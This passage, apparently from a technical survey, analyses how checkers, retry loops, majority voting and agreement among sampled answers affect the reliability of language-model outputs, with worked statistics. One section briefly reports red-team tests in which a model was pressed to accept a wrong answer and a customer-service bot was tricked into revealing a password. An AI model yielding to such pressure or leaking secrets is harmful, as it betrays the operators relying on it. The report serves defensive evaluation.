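All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar reanalysed the samples for 17 of them and reports that the false acceptance rate on HumanEval rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, although it seems to contradict the original finding because the two studies measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing code that is wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong code that passes.

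A stronger model can have a higher f, the share of wrong code that passes the tests, and still have less wrong code among the code that passes, because it writes much less wrong code overall. Suppose a strong model has a success rate of 0.9 and f = 0.31, and a weak one has a success rate of 0.1 and f = 0.015. About 3% of the strong model's passing code is wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Because the tests can miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, a team that switches to a better model should measure f again.

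Iyengar found the same ordering on CodeContests by running 80,403 programs written by three other models, also from 2024. For checkers that give a score, the effect depended on the threshold for acceptance. With one fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 scoring models did.

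Language models acting as checkers also fit the formula. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers and regenerated each answer until the checker accepted one, up to a limit of ten attempts. It uses a single round of checks to estimate each pair's eventual gain in accuracy. These estimates tracked the measured gains better with ten attempts than with three, as expected if accuracy approaches a ceiling set by the checker.

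### When a checker's errors cluster on the same tasks

The running example gave every task the same false acceptance rate. Suppose the tests pass every output on a fifth of the easy tasks and a fifth of the hard ones, and are perfect on the rest. The average of f is still 0.2, and the results of first attempts are the same, with correct outputs passing on 50% of tasks and wrong ones on 10%. But no wrong output passes after that, because every task with useless tests ended on the first attempt. After four attempts, the team has accepted correct outputs on 63.8% of tasks and wrong outputs on 10%. When the errors were spread evenly, it accepted wrong outputs on 24.6%.

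Real test suites fall between these cases. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate was zero for most problems and high for a few. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of their effect to problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed were correct.

Wrongful rejections can also be correlated. If a checker cannot read the format a model uses for its correct answers to a task, τ is zero for that task, and only wrong outputs can pass.

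*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, measures how strongly a checker's errors cluster among answers to the same prompt. GRPO is a training method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Xin generated eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them with simple rule-based checkers. The correlation between a checker's errors on two answers to the same prompt was 0.53. By the formula for effective sample size, eight answers to one prompt give as much information about the checker's error rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 answers to different prompts.

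The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was about 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.66 for intervals and tuples, but close to zero for answers with a unit attached. Partial results for a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall value, 0.66. Xin pooled all prompts, so part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty, as with the failure correlation ρ. Either way, someone who doesn't know which prompts cause trouble learns little about how the checker performs on other prompts by checking seven more answers to the same one.

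### Asking for more checks

Running a fixed set of unit tests twice on the same output normally gives the same result, so the second run adds nothing. A language model judge may give different verdicts on different calls, and a team can call it k times, with k odd, and accept the output if most verdicts approve it. If the verdicts on a wrong output were independent, each with a false acceptance rate of f = 0.2, a majority of three would lower that rate to 0.104. But some wrong answers are much more convincing than others, and a judge that approves a convincing one will probably approve it again.

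Iyengar gives the exact condition for repeated checking to lower precision. Write T_k and F_k for the probabilities that a majority of k checks accepts a correct output and a wrong one. The ceiling on a task with success rate p is then pT_k/(pT_k + (1 − p)F_k). It is lower with k checks than with one if

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, if false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong outputs fool a check three times in four, and the rest fool it one time in twenty. Checks always accept 90% of correct outputs and never accept the others. A single check accepts 47% of wrong outputs. With many checks, the majority accepts all of the convincing ones, or 60%, while the acceptance of correct outputs stays at 90%. For a task with p = 0.4, precision falls from 56% to 50%.

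Real judges can meet this condition. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by a larger factor, but the share of problems that ended with a correct answer changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the extra checks mostly wasted money.

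On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges became more useful with repetition. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The share of questions with a correct final answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. A team should therefore test repeated checking on its own kind of task before paying for it.

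Using different judges does not make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provides as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. These effective numbers summarise average correlation. The 5.1% is more useful for deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel, because it is the share of items on which requiring unanimity would still let a mistake through.

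### Regenerating until enough checkers approve

The approval threshold doesn't have to be a majority. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) proposes choosing both the number of checkers, n, and the number of approvals an output needs, k. If fewer than k checkers approve, the model generates a new output, and the process repeats until an output gets at least k approvals.

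A stricter threshold can reject bad outputs that a majority vote would accept. Suppose a check approves a good output 95% of the time and a bad one 75% of the time. A majority vote of 20 checks would accept nearly every good output, but also 99% of the bad ones. Requiring 18 approvals would accept 92% of the good outputs and 9% of the bad ones.

Watts and Sokol offer two ways to predict the results. The simpler one uses four measured quantities: the share b of outputs that are bad, the average approval rates for good and bad outputs, and the cost c_r of one check relative to generating one output. Let T and F be the binomial probabilities that a good and a bad output get at least k approvals from n checks. Then

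failure rate = bF / (bF + (1 − b)T)

cost per accepted output = (1 + n × c_r) / (bF + (1 − b)T).

One estimator gives the failure rate as 1 − a/s, where T and F are the checker's acceptance rates and 1 − b is the success rate. It treats all bad outputs as equally convincing, which makes the method look safer than it is. The other estimator measures an approval rate for each sampled output separately, then uses those rates to calculate what share of the accepted outputs would be bad.

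In a 2026 version of the paper, Watts and Sokol tested both estimators on two prompts. In the first, they gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem and then pressed it to accept a wrong answer. In the second, they tried to trick a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 into revealing a password. Each test used six checkers and ran until the system had accepted 1,000 outputs.

| | Mathematics problem | Password |
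|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checks | 62% | 22% |
| Approval rate, good outputs | 73% | 95% |
| Approval rate, bad outputs | 21% | 18% |
| Predicted failure rate, simpler estimator | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted failure rate, separate approval rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured failure rate | 15.6% | 3.2% |

On the mathematics problem, an accepted output cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one, close to the predicted 6.4 and 6.5. The 2026 version gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match the 2024 version's rule, which accepts an output with three or more approvals and rejects one with four or more disapprovals.

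With better choices of n and k, the more cautious estimator predicts that each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds about 10 times the cost of an unchecked output on the mathematics problem, and 13 times that cost on the password task. On that basis, the paper suggests that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked output on the mathematics problem and 160 times as much on the password task.

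#### What the proof assumes

The 2026 version proves that such an exponential decline is possible in the limit. Each possible output has its own approval probability. If this is 0.95 for the safest-looking output and 0.80 for the next one, a team can require a share of approvals between the two, such as 90%. As the number of checks grows, the first output's chance of passing approaches 1, while the second's shrinks exponentially. The cost grows in proportion to the number of checks, so the failure rate falls exponentially with cost.

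The argument assumes that votes on the same output are independent draws with the same approval probability, and that each regenerated output is independent of the rejected ones. Votes can still be correlated across outputs, since one bad answer may fool most checks and another almost none. The argument also requires the output with the highest approval probability to be safe. If that output is bad, stricter thresholds make the system more likely to return it.

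A fixed test suite doesn't meet these conditions. Every output either always passes or always fails, so a wrong output that the tests miss passes as often as the correct ones, and no threshold can separate them. With language model judges, it is hard to know whether the condition holds. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible outputs is enormous.

The one-in-a-trillion figures come from samples of 50 or 100 outputs. If one output in 10,000 is bad and always gets full approval, the failure rate can't fall below about one in 10,000. Yet 99% of 100-output samples would contain no such output. Each test also used a single prompt, so the results don't show how well one threshold would work across tasks of varying difficulty.

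### Tasks with many steps

False acceptances can do more harm in long tasks. Suppose a program solves a task step by step, checks each result, and retries only the current step when the check fails. This avoids starting again from the beginning, but each accepted result becomes the input for the next step, even if it is wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse this procedure. Let q be the probability that the checker rejects an attempt at a step, and w the share of accepted results that are wrong. With up to N attempts, the step hits a dead end with probability q^N, and the task stops there. Otherwise the checker accepts something, which is wrong with probability w. If q and w are the same at every step, the probability that all L steps end with correct results is

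[(1 − q^N)(1 − w)]^L.

Making more attempts reduces q^N but doesn't change w. The table gives the probability of completing 100 steps without a mistake when the checker rejects half of all attempts.

| Attempts allowed per step | 1 in 5,000 accepted steps wrong | 1 in 100 accepted steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 8% |
| 12 | 96% | 36% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 37% |

Liu and colleagues note that with a cap of 12 attempts per step, the program might need up to 1,200 attempts but would use fewer than 200 on average. For the program to complete all 100 steps correctly 95% of the time, at most about one in 1,950 accepted steps can be wrong, however many retries the team allows.

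This is a worst case, because a later step may repair an earlier mistake. The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes the same limits on q and w for every step. In practice, some steps are harder, and a result that passes after several rejections is more likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues' experiments compare whole answers and don't test this procedure directly.

Longer tasks therefore need more precise checks, which may also reject more correct work. If the number of checks per step grows with the logarithm of L and all of them must approve, the chance of accepting a correct step can fall as a power of L. The total cost then grows faster than L log L. Liu and colleagues show that requiring only a majority to approve avoids this if the checks are independent, approve correct steps more than half the time, and approve wrong steps less than half the time. Iyengar's MATH-500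 results show that judges don't always meet the last condition.

### Improving the checker

Proof checkers avoid most of these problems. Since f is zero, more attempts only cost money. The remaining risk is that someone translated the original problem into formal language incorrectly, in which case the model can prove the wrong statement and pass. Most tasks have no such checker.

Better tests raise the limit on what other improvements can achieve. On a hard task in the running example, lowering f from 0.2 to 0.02 raises precision from 36% to 85%. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that use tools to check answers, proves in a simplified setting that raising a checker's rate of rejecting wrong outputs always improves the final choice among two or more candidates. Because test quality varies so much between tasks, a team can gain most by improving its worst tests first.

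A stricter threshold also raises precision if it reduces f by a larger factor than it reduces τ. Suppose a team tightens the checker so that τ falls from 1 to 0.7 and f from 0.2 to 0.05. On hard tasks, the share of passes that are correct rises from 36% to 61%, but the average number of attempts needed to get a pass rises from 3.6 to 8.7.

The right threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the team can make. Iyengar examined a language model that scored a coding agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. This comparison counts a rejected patch as a failure and gives no credit for stopping wrong patches. When Iyengar's method chose the threshold to maximise resolved issues, it used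 no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

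## What agreement among regenerated outputs shows

Many tasks, such as answering history questions, have no automatic checker, and paying a person to check an answer may cost more than the answer is worth. The usual substitute is to ask the model several times and compare its answers. If they match, the software returns the shared answer and may also treat the match as a sign that the answer is correct.

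### Voting and semantic entropy

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method of voting over sampled answers, in 2023. The model works through a problem several times at a temperature above zero, and the software returns the most common final answer. People usually call this majority voting, although the winning answer may have fewer than half the votes.

Software can easily compare numbers or option letters, but two sentences can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar also proposed in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. A separate language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, with P(c) as the share of answers in group c, the score is

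−Σ P(c) log P(c).

Ten answers score 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.90 if they split by meaning into groups of six, three and one, and 2.30 if they all mean different things. A high score suggests that the answer may be wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature* in 2024. Chauhan (2026) points out in *DECK*, a single-author classification of errors, that they aimed to detect fluent wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, and set aside misconceptions that a model repeats. A low score therefore never guaranteed a correct answer. But Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that other systems now use agreement as a general confidence score, for example to decide which answers need a more expensive model.

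### What five matching answers are worth

Suppose a model answers two kinds of question. On 80% of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.8, and two wrong answers to the same question almost never match. On the other 20%, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right answer with probability 0.1. A single answer is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

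Now the model answers a question five times and all five answers match. The two ways this can happen have probabilities

P(match and right) = 0.8 × 0.8^5 + 0.2 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.262

P(match and wrong) = 0.2 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.066.

The shared answer is right with probability 0.262/(0.262 + 0.066) = 0.80. Someone who knew only the average success rate might assume that every question has a success rate of 0.66 and a single possible wrong answer. They would then calculate the probability as 0.66^5/(0.66^5 + 0.34^5) = 0.965.

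| Matching answers | Actual probability of being right | Calculated from the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 99.9% |

A second answer is worth generating because a match rules out nearly all the scattered errors. Further matches add nothing, because long runs of identical answers are equally common whether the model favours the right answer or a wrong one. The probability that the repeated answer is right therefore stays at 80%, the share of questions where the model favours the right answer.

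More agreement can even mean that an answer is less likely to be right. If the repeated wrong answer had probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, five matching answers would be right 69% of the time and ten only 55%, because longer runs of matching answers would come increasingly from questions the model gets wrong.

### The limit of voting

For any one task, let p(a) be the probability that an attempt gives answer a. As the number of attempts n grows, the law of large numbers makes the share of attempts with answer a approach p(a). The winner of the vote is then the answer with the highest probability, as long as there is no tie. Voting on this task ends up right if that answer is correct and wrong otherwise. Averaged over all tasks, the accuracy of voting converges to

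the share of tasks whose most common answer is correct.

Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. In the example above it is 80%, so voting improves on the 66% accuracy of a single answer but cannot reach the 100% that a perfect checker would eventually allow.

The failure correlation ρ doesn't determine this limit. In the running example, ρ is 0.64 and hard tasks have a success rate of 0.1, regardless of how the wrong answers are distributed. If the wrong answers to each hard task are spread evenly over 90 values, each value has a probability of 0.01, so the correct answer is the most common and voting eventually gets every task right. If all the wrong answers to each hard task are the same, voting stays at 50% accuracy.

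Bay and Yearick measured the limit using a log of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of the 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 attempts, and further attempts hardly changed it. Yet at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of problems, so on 43% of problems the model produced the correct answer but voting did not select it.

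Bay and Yearick calculate an effective number of answers, 1/Σ p(a)², which equals k if the model gives k answers equally often and is smaller if it favours some of them. The median was about 13, far fewer than the 256 attempts.

The same log contains the best evidence for voting. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting got 45% right. More than half of voting's correct results therefore came from problems on which most attempts failed, but the errors were too scattered for any single wrong answer to outvote the correct one.

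Stronger models leave a smaller gap between the accuracy of voting and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On GSM8K, that share rounded to 100% for both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, while voting raised accuracy from 77% to 87% for the 8B model and from 93% to 97% for the 70B model. On harder problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%, even with the best of the voting and learned scoring methods they tried.

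Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to raise the limit either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

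### Why more samples can make a vote worse

When the most common answer to a task is wrong, adding more attempts makes a vote among them more likely to select that answer. A single attempt still has some chance of being right, but a vote over enough attempts is almost always wrong.

Accuracy over a collection of tasks can therefore rise and then fall as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9, half have 0.45, and each task has only one possible wrong answer. A single attempt is right 67.5% of the time. Voting over three or five attempts raises accuracy to 69.9%, but it drops to 69.4% with seven attempts and about 58% with 101, and approaches 50% with more.

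The early gain comes from the easy tasks, where the vote settles quickly. If the two leading answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the gap between their vote shares exceeds random variation once n is larger than roughly (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)². That is about 2 attempts for 0.9 against 0.1, and 100 for 0.55 against 0.45. With few attempts, the correct answer to a harder task often wins by luck, but this becomes rarer as attempts are added. Bay and Yearick use the same mechanism to explain why Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that voting accuracy did not always rise with the number of model calls.

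Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna that used science questions from GPQA Diamond. In that study, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another. Average accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because a question with a 5% success rate can lose at most 5 points, while one with a 60% success rate can gain up to 40.

### How often models repeat the same error

The value of agreement depends on how many wrong answers recur. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a strict test for recurrence, comparing a model's answer at temperature zero with 15 more sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong first answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

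They counted both kinds on trivia and science questions for nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore exposes a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

The frequency of repeated errors varies widely under a looser definition, which requires only two of three wrong answers to match. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each question three times. Among the questions a model got wrong all three times, at least two answers matched on 16% to 77%, depending on the model and dataset. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. Requiring matching answers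 to imply each other, instead of merely sharing enough words, lowered the range to 7% to 56%. Grading mistakes explain little of this agreement. An automated recheck of 1,214 repeated answers from one model found only six that were correct.

Training a model to reason at length before answering might be expected to scatter its errors or to concentrate them, but comparing two different models can't settle the matter because they differ in many other ways. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. If n wrong answers include n_a copies of answer a, this is

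Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase remained when Althoubi kept only the problems with at least two errors both with and without reasoning, so the harder problems that reasoning leaves unsolved don't fully explain it.

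But models also make fewer errors when they reason. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Model size on its own didn't concentrate errors in this study. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen3 model's wrong answers matched each other slightly less often than the smaller model's did on every benchmark.

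A model can fail a question repeatedly without repeating the same wrong answer. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two sets of documents for each question. Models were 3 to 10.7 times as likely to fail on the second set after failing on the first as after succeeding on it, with a ratio of 6.8 for GPT-5.5. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but differences in difficulty alone could produce such ratios. In the running example, a second attempt fails 82% of the time after a failure and 18% after a success, a ratio of 4.6, even if no two wrong answers are ever the same.

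### Which detectors miss repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on both kinds of error. The first is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The second is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The third is semantic entropy over ten samples, and the fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's internal activations.

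The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
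| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeat. Some of that drop follows from the definition, because an error counts as repeated only if the samples agree, and agreement lowers semantic entropy. The drop for the other detectors is more informative because none of them compares samples. A repeated error also tends to resemble a correct answer in its token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in the model's activations.

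Darshan and colleagues faced the same circularity and tested detectors that use only one output. Two of their models were diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A detector trained on how confidence changed during those steps scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. These errors are harder to detect than others, but they can be detected.

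Rewording the question may not expose errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist across prompts. In one example from a medical dataset, two versions of Llama 3 make the same mistake, but only one makes it consistently.

### Help from a second model

A second model helps if it doesn't share the first one's repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that, among questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

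The worked example shows how much this could be worth. Model A has given five matching answers, which are right with probability 0.80. Suppose model B is right 80% of the time on the questions where A favours the right answer. On a tenth of the questions where A favours a wrong answer, B gives that same wrong answer with probability 0.8, and on the rest it never does. If one answer from B matches A's, the probability that both are right is

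(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.976.

Further answers from A could not achieve this, no matter how many there were. If B gave the same wrong answer as A on half of those questions, the result would be 0.89, and if it did so on all of them, the match would add nothing. Ding's exploratory comparison suggests that some shared errors are normal, since the smaller GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

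*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) applies the same idea to voting. It compares the most common answer from several models with the most common answer from an equal number of samples from one model, and identifies uncorrelated errors as the deciding factor in whether using several models helps. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores uncertainty by adding differences in meaning between models' answers to the differences among one model's answers. The combined score beat single-model methods across a wide range of datasets, but according to the paper, it can understate uncertainty when the models share training data.

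A second model can help detect errors without generating its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model, which requires no extra generation or labelled data. Tan and colleagues' method also has the second model read the answer, but its probe needs labelled examples. It improved detection of repeated errors for all four models they tested. In one comparison, where Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the score from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best setting used none of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the second model being stronger as well as different.

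Chauhan's results fit that explanation. GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.84 at detecting errors of all kinds in Llama-3-8B's trivia answers, compared with 0.81 for the best method that compared samples. The best judge and the best comparison method both scored 0.65 on GPT-4o's answers. On questions that have no answer, three models confidently invented one 88% to 93% of the time, and no single method based on comparing samples, token probabilities or a judge scored above 0.59. A probe on Llama-3-8B's activations scored slightly higher at two of the four layers tested (0.61 and 0.63). Chauhan recommends screening out such questions before scoring any answers, because a second model may lack the same knowledge.

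### When agreement is useful

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when a question has many possible answers and errors scatter among them. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from GPT-4.1 models in a graduate course, with 50 answers to each question. Two random guesses would match one time in a thousand on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999, and one time in four on GPQA Diamond, which has four options. The level of agreement correlated with whether the most common answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. These correlations are too weak to justify accepting an answer on agreement alone.

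Agreement was least reliable for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers agreed less often, and when they reached similar agreement they were wrong 36% to 43% of the time. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced that error rate from 39% to 28%. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 had higher agreement without higher accuracy. A team therefore can't apply one model's threshold, such as "accept at 80% agreement", to another model without testing it on questions with known answers.

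Disagreement requires weaker conditions to be useful than agreement does. In the worked example, if a model answers the same question twice and the answers differ, the first is right only 41% of the time, compared with 80% if they match. Checking whether the answers differ requires one more attempt and no labelled data. This comparison catches more errors when a larger share of them vary between attempts, whatever the model does on the questions where it repeats a mistake.

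The comparison requires correct answers to match each other. Two good summaries can emphasise different points, and two correct patches can change different functions, so a difference between them is weak evidence that either is wrong. For code, a team can run both patches on the same inputs and compare the results as it would compare short answers, though a mistake that both patches share will still produce matching results.

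## Estimating failure correlation from repeated runs

The worked examples so far began with known success rates, correlations and checker errors. A team has to estimate these for its own tasks, usually from a pilot, a small set of attempts made before the main work. The pilot should use M tasks picked at random from the work the team expects to do, with n fresh attempts at each. For every attempt, the team records whether the output was correct, whether the checker accepted it and what it cost. The team can count false acceptances only by comparing the correctness labels with the checker's verdicts.

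All n attempts should run even if the first one succeeds. Logs from a live retry loop are a poor substitute because the loop stops at the first success, so a task that succeeds immediately appears to have a 100% success rate even though a second attempt might have failed. Spreading the attempts at each task over several sessions also helps, since it keeps one outage from making a task look hard. A slow service could have had this effect in the tests by Mustahsan and colleagues.

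### More tasks or more attempts

The average result of n attempts at one task has variance

s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

where s is the average success rate and ρ the failure correlation. If each attempt were at a different task, the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The n correlated attempts are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of samples, and it approaches 1/ρ as n grows. In the running example, where ρ is 0.64, ten attempts at a task are worth 1.48 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1.56. Bay and Yearick calculate that the 10,000 attempts per problem in Brown and colleagues' logs are worth about two.

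The limit applies only to estimating the average success rate over a collection of tasks. Ten thousand attempts at one problem still measure its success rate precisely, and may find a correct answer that ten attempts would miss.

With M tasks and n attempts at each, the standard error of the average success rate is the square root of

[s(1 − s)/M] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding attempts per task shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 attempts in the running example.

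| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 points |

For a fixed total number of attempts, one attempt per task gives the most precise average, but estimating ρ requires at least two. New tasks also cost more than new attempts if someone has to write a reference answer or a test suite for each. If preparing a task costs as much as t attempts, the standard error of the average for a given budget is smallest when n is about √(t(1 − ρ)/ρ). For t = 20 and ρ = 0.64, that is three or four attempts per task.

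### Calculating ρ by hand

The usual estimator comes from the analysis of variance, which compares differences between tasks with differences between attempts at the same task. Let p̂_i be the share of attempts at task i that succeeded and p̄ the average of these shares. The two quantities to compare are

MS_between = n × Σ(p̂_i − p̄)² / (M − 1)

MS_within = n × Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) / (M(n − 1)),

and the estimate is

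ρ̂ = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (n − 1) × MS_within).

The subtraction is necessary because measured success rates vary by chance. Even if every task had a true rate of 0.5, four of five attempts would succeed on some tasks and only one of five on others.

Suppose a team makes five attempts at each of six tasks and counts 5, 5, 4, 1, 0 and 0 successes. The measured rates are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Their squared distances from the average are 0.25 for four of the tasks and 0.09 for the other two, which add up to 1.18. Only the tasks with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 contribute to the variation within tasks, at 0.16 each. So

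MS_between = 5 × 1.18 / 5 = 1.18

MS_within = 5 × 0.32 / (6 × 4) = 0.067

ρ̂ = (1.18 − 0.067) / (1.18 + 4 × 0.067) = 0.77.

Five runs of one task are then worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent runs.

The estimator is unreliable when there are very few failures. Suppose 100 tasks with five attempts each produce three failures. ρ̂ is slightly below zero if the failures fall on three different tasks and 0.5 if they all fall on one. Bay and Yearick recommend replacing negative estimates with zero on benchmarks that a model has nearly mastered. This removes impossible values but doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

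### Fitting the distribution of success rates

A value of ρ is enough to predict the second attempt. For later attempts, a team needs the whole distribution of success rates, and the common choice is again the beta distribution with parameters α and β. If a task's rate comes from that distribution, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n and B is the beta function. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. The team multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The correlation is then 1/(α + β + 1).

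The best beta-binomial fit to the six tasks has α = β = 0.22, which gives ρ = 0.69 instead of 0.77. With so little data, two reasonable methods can easily differ by this much. The beta-binomial fit can also handle tasks with different numbers of attempts.

It misleads when the true distribution has a different shape, and a small pilot may not reveal the difference. In the 2026 version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez prove in a related setting that counts from n attempts determine only the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Two attempts per task therefore determine only s and ρ. Any two distributions with the same first n moments fit the pilot equally well, even if they give different predictions for the hundredth attempt.

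One extension assumes that a share π₀ of tasks is impossible, with a success rate of exactly zero, and that the success rates of the rest follow a beta distribution. The probability of no successes in n attempts is then π₀ + (1 − π₀) × B(α, n + β)/B(α, β). This helps if some tasks have broken tests or need a tool the model doesn't have, but a beta distribution with a small α also produces many tasks with no successes. The beta distribution fitted to the six tasks predicts that 34% of tasks will have no successes in five attempts, and two of the six had none. There is no reason in these data to add impossible tasks, but the data don't rule them out, and a fitted π₀ may be only a guess about what happens beyond the pilot.

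The non-parametric alternative assumes no particular shape for the distribution of success rates. Iyengar places 200 possible success rates between 0 and 1, including both ends, and uses an algorithm to find the weights that make the observed counts most probable. This can represent the two groups in the running example, which a beta distribution cannot. But the weights near zero may change a lot from one pilot to the next.

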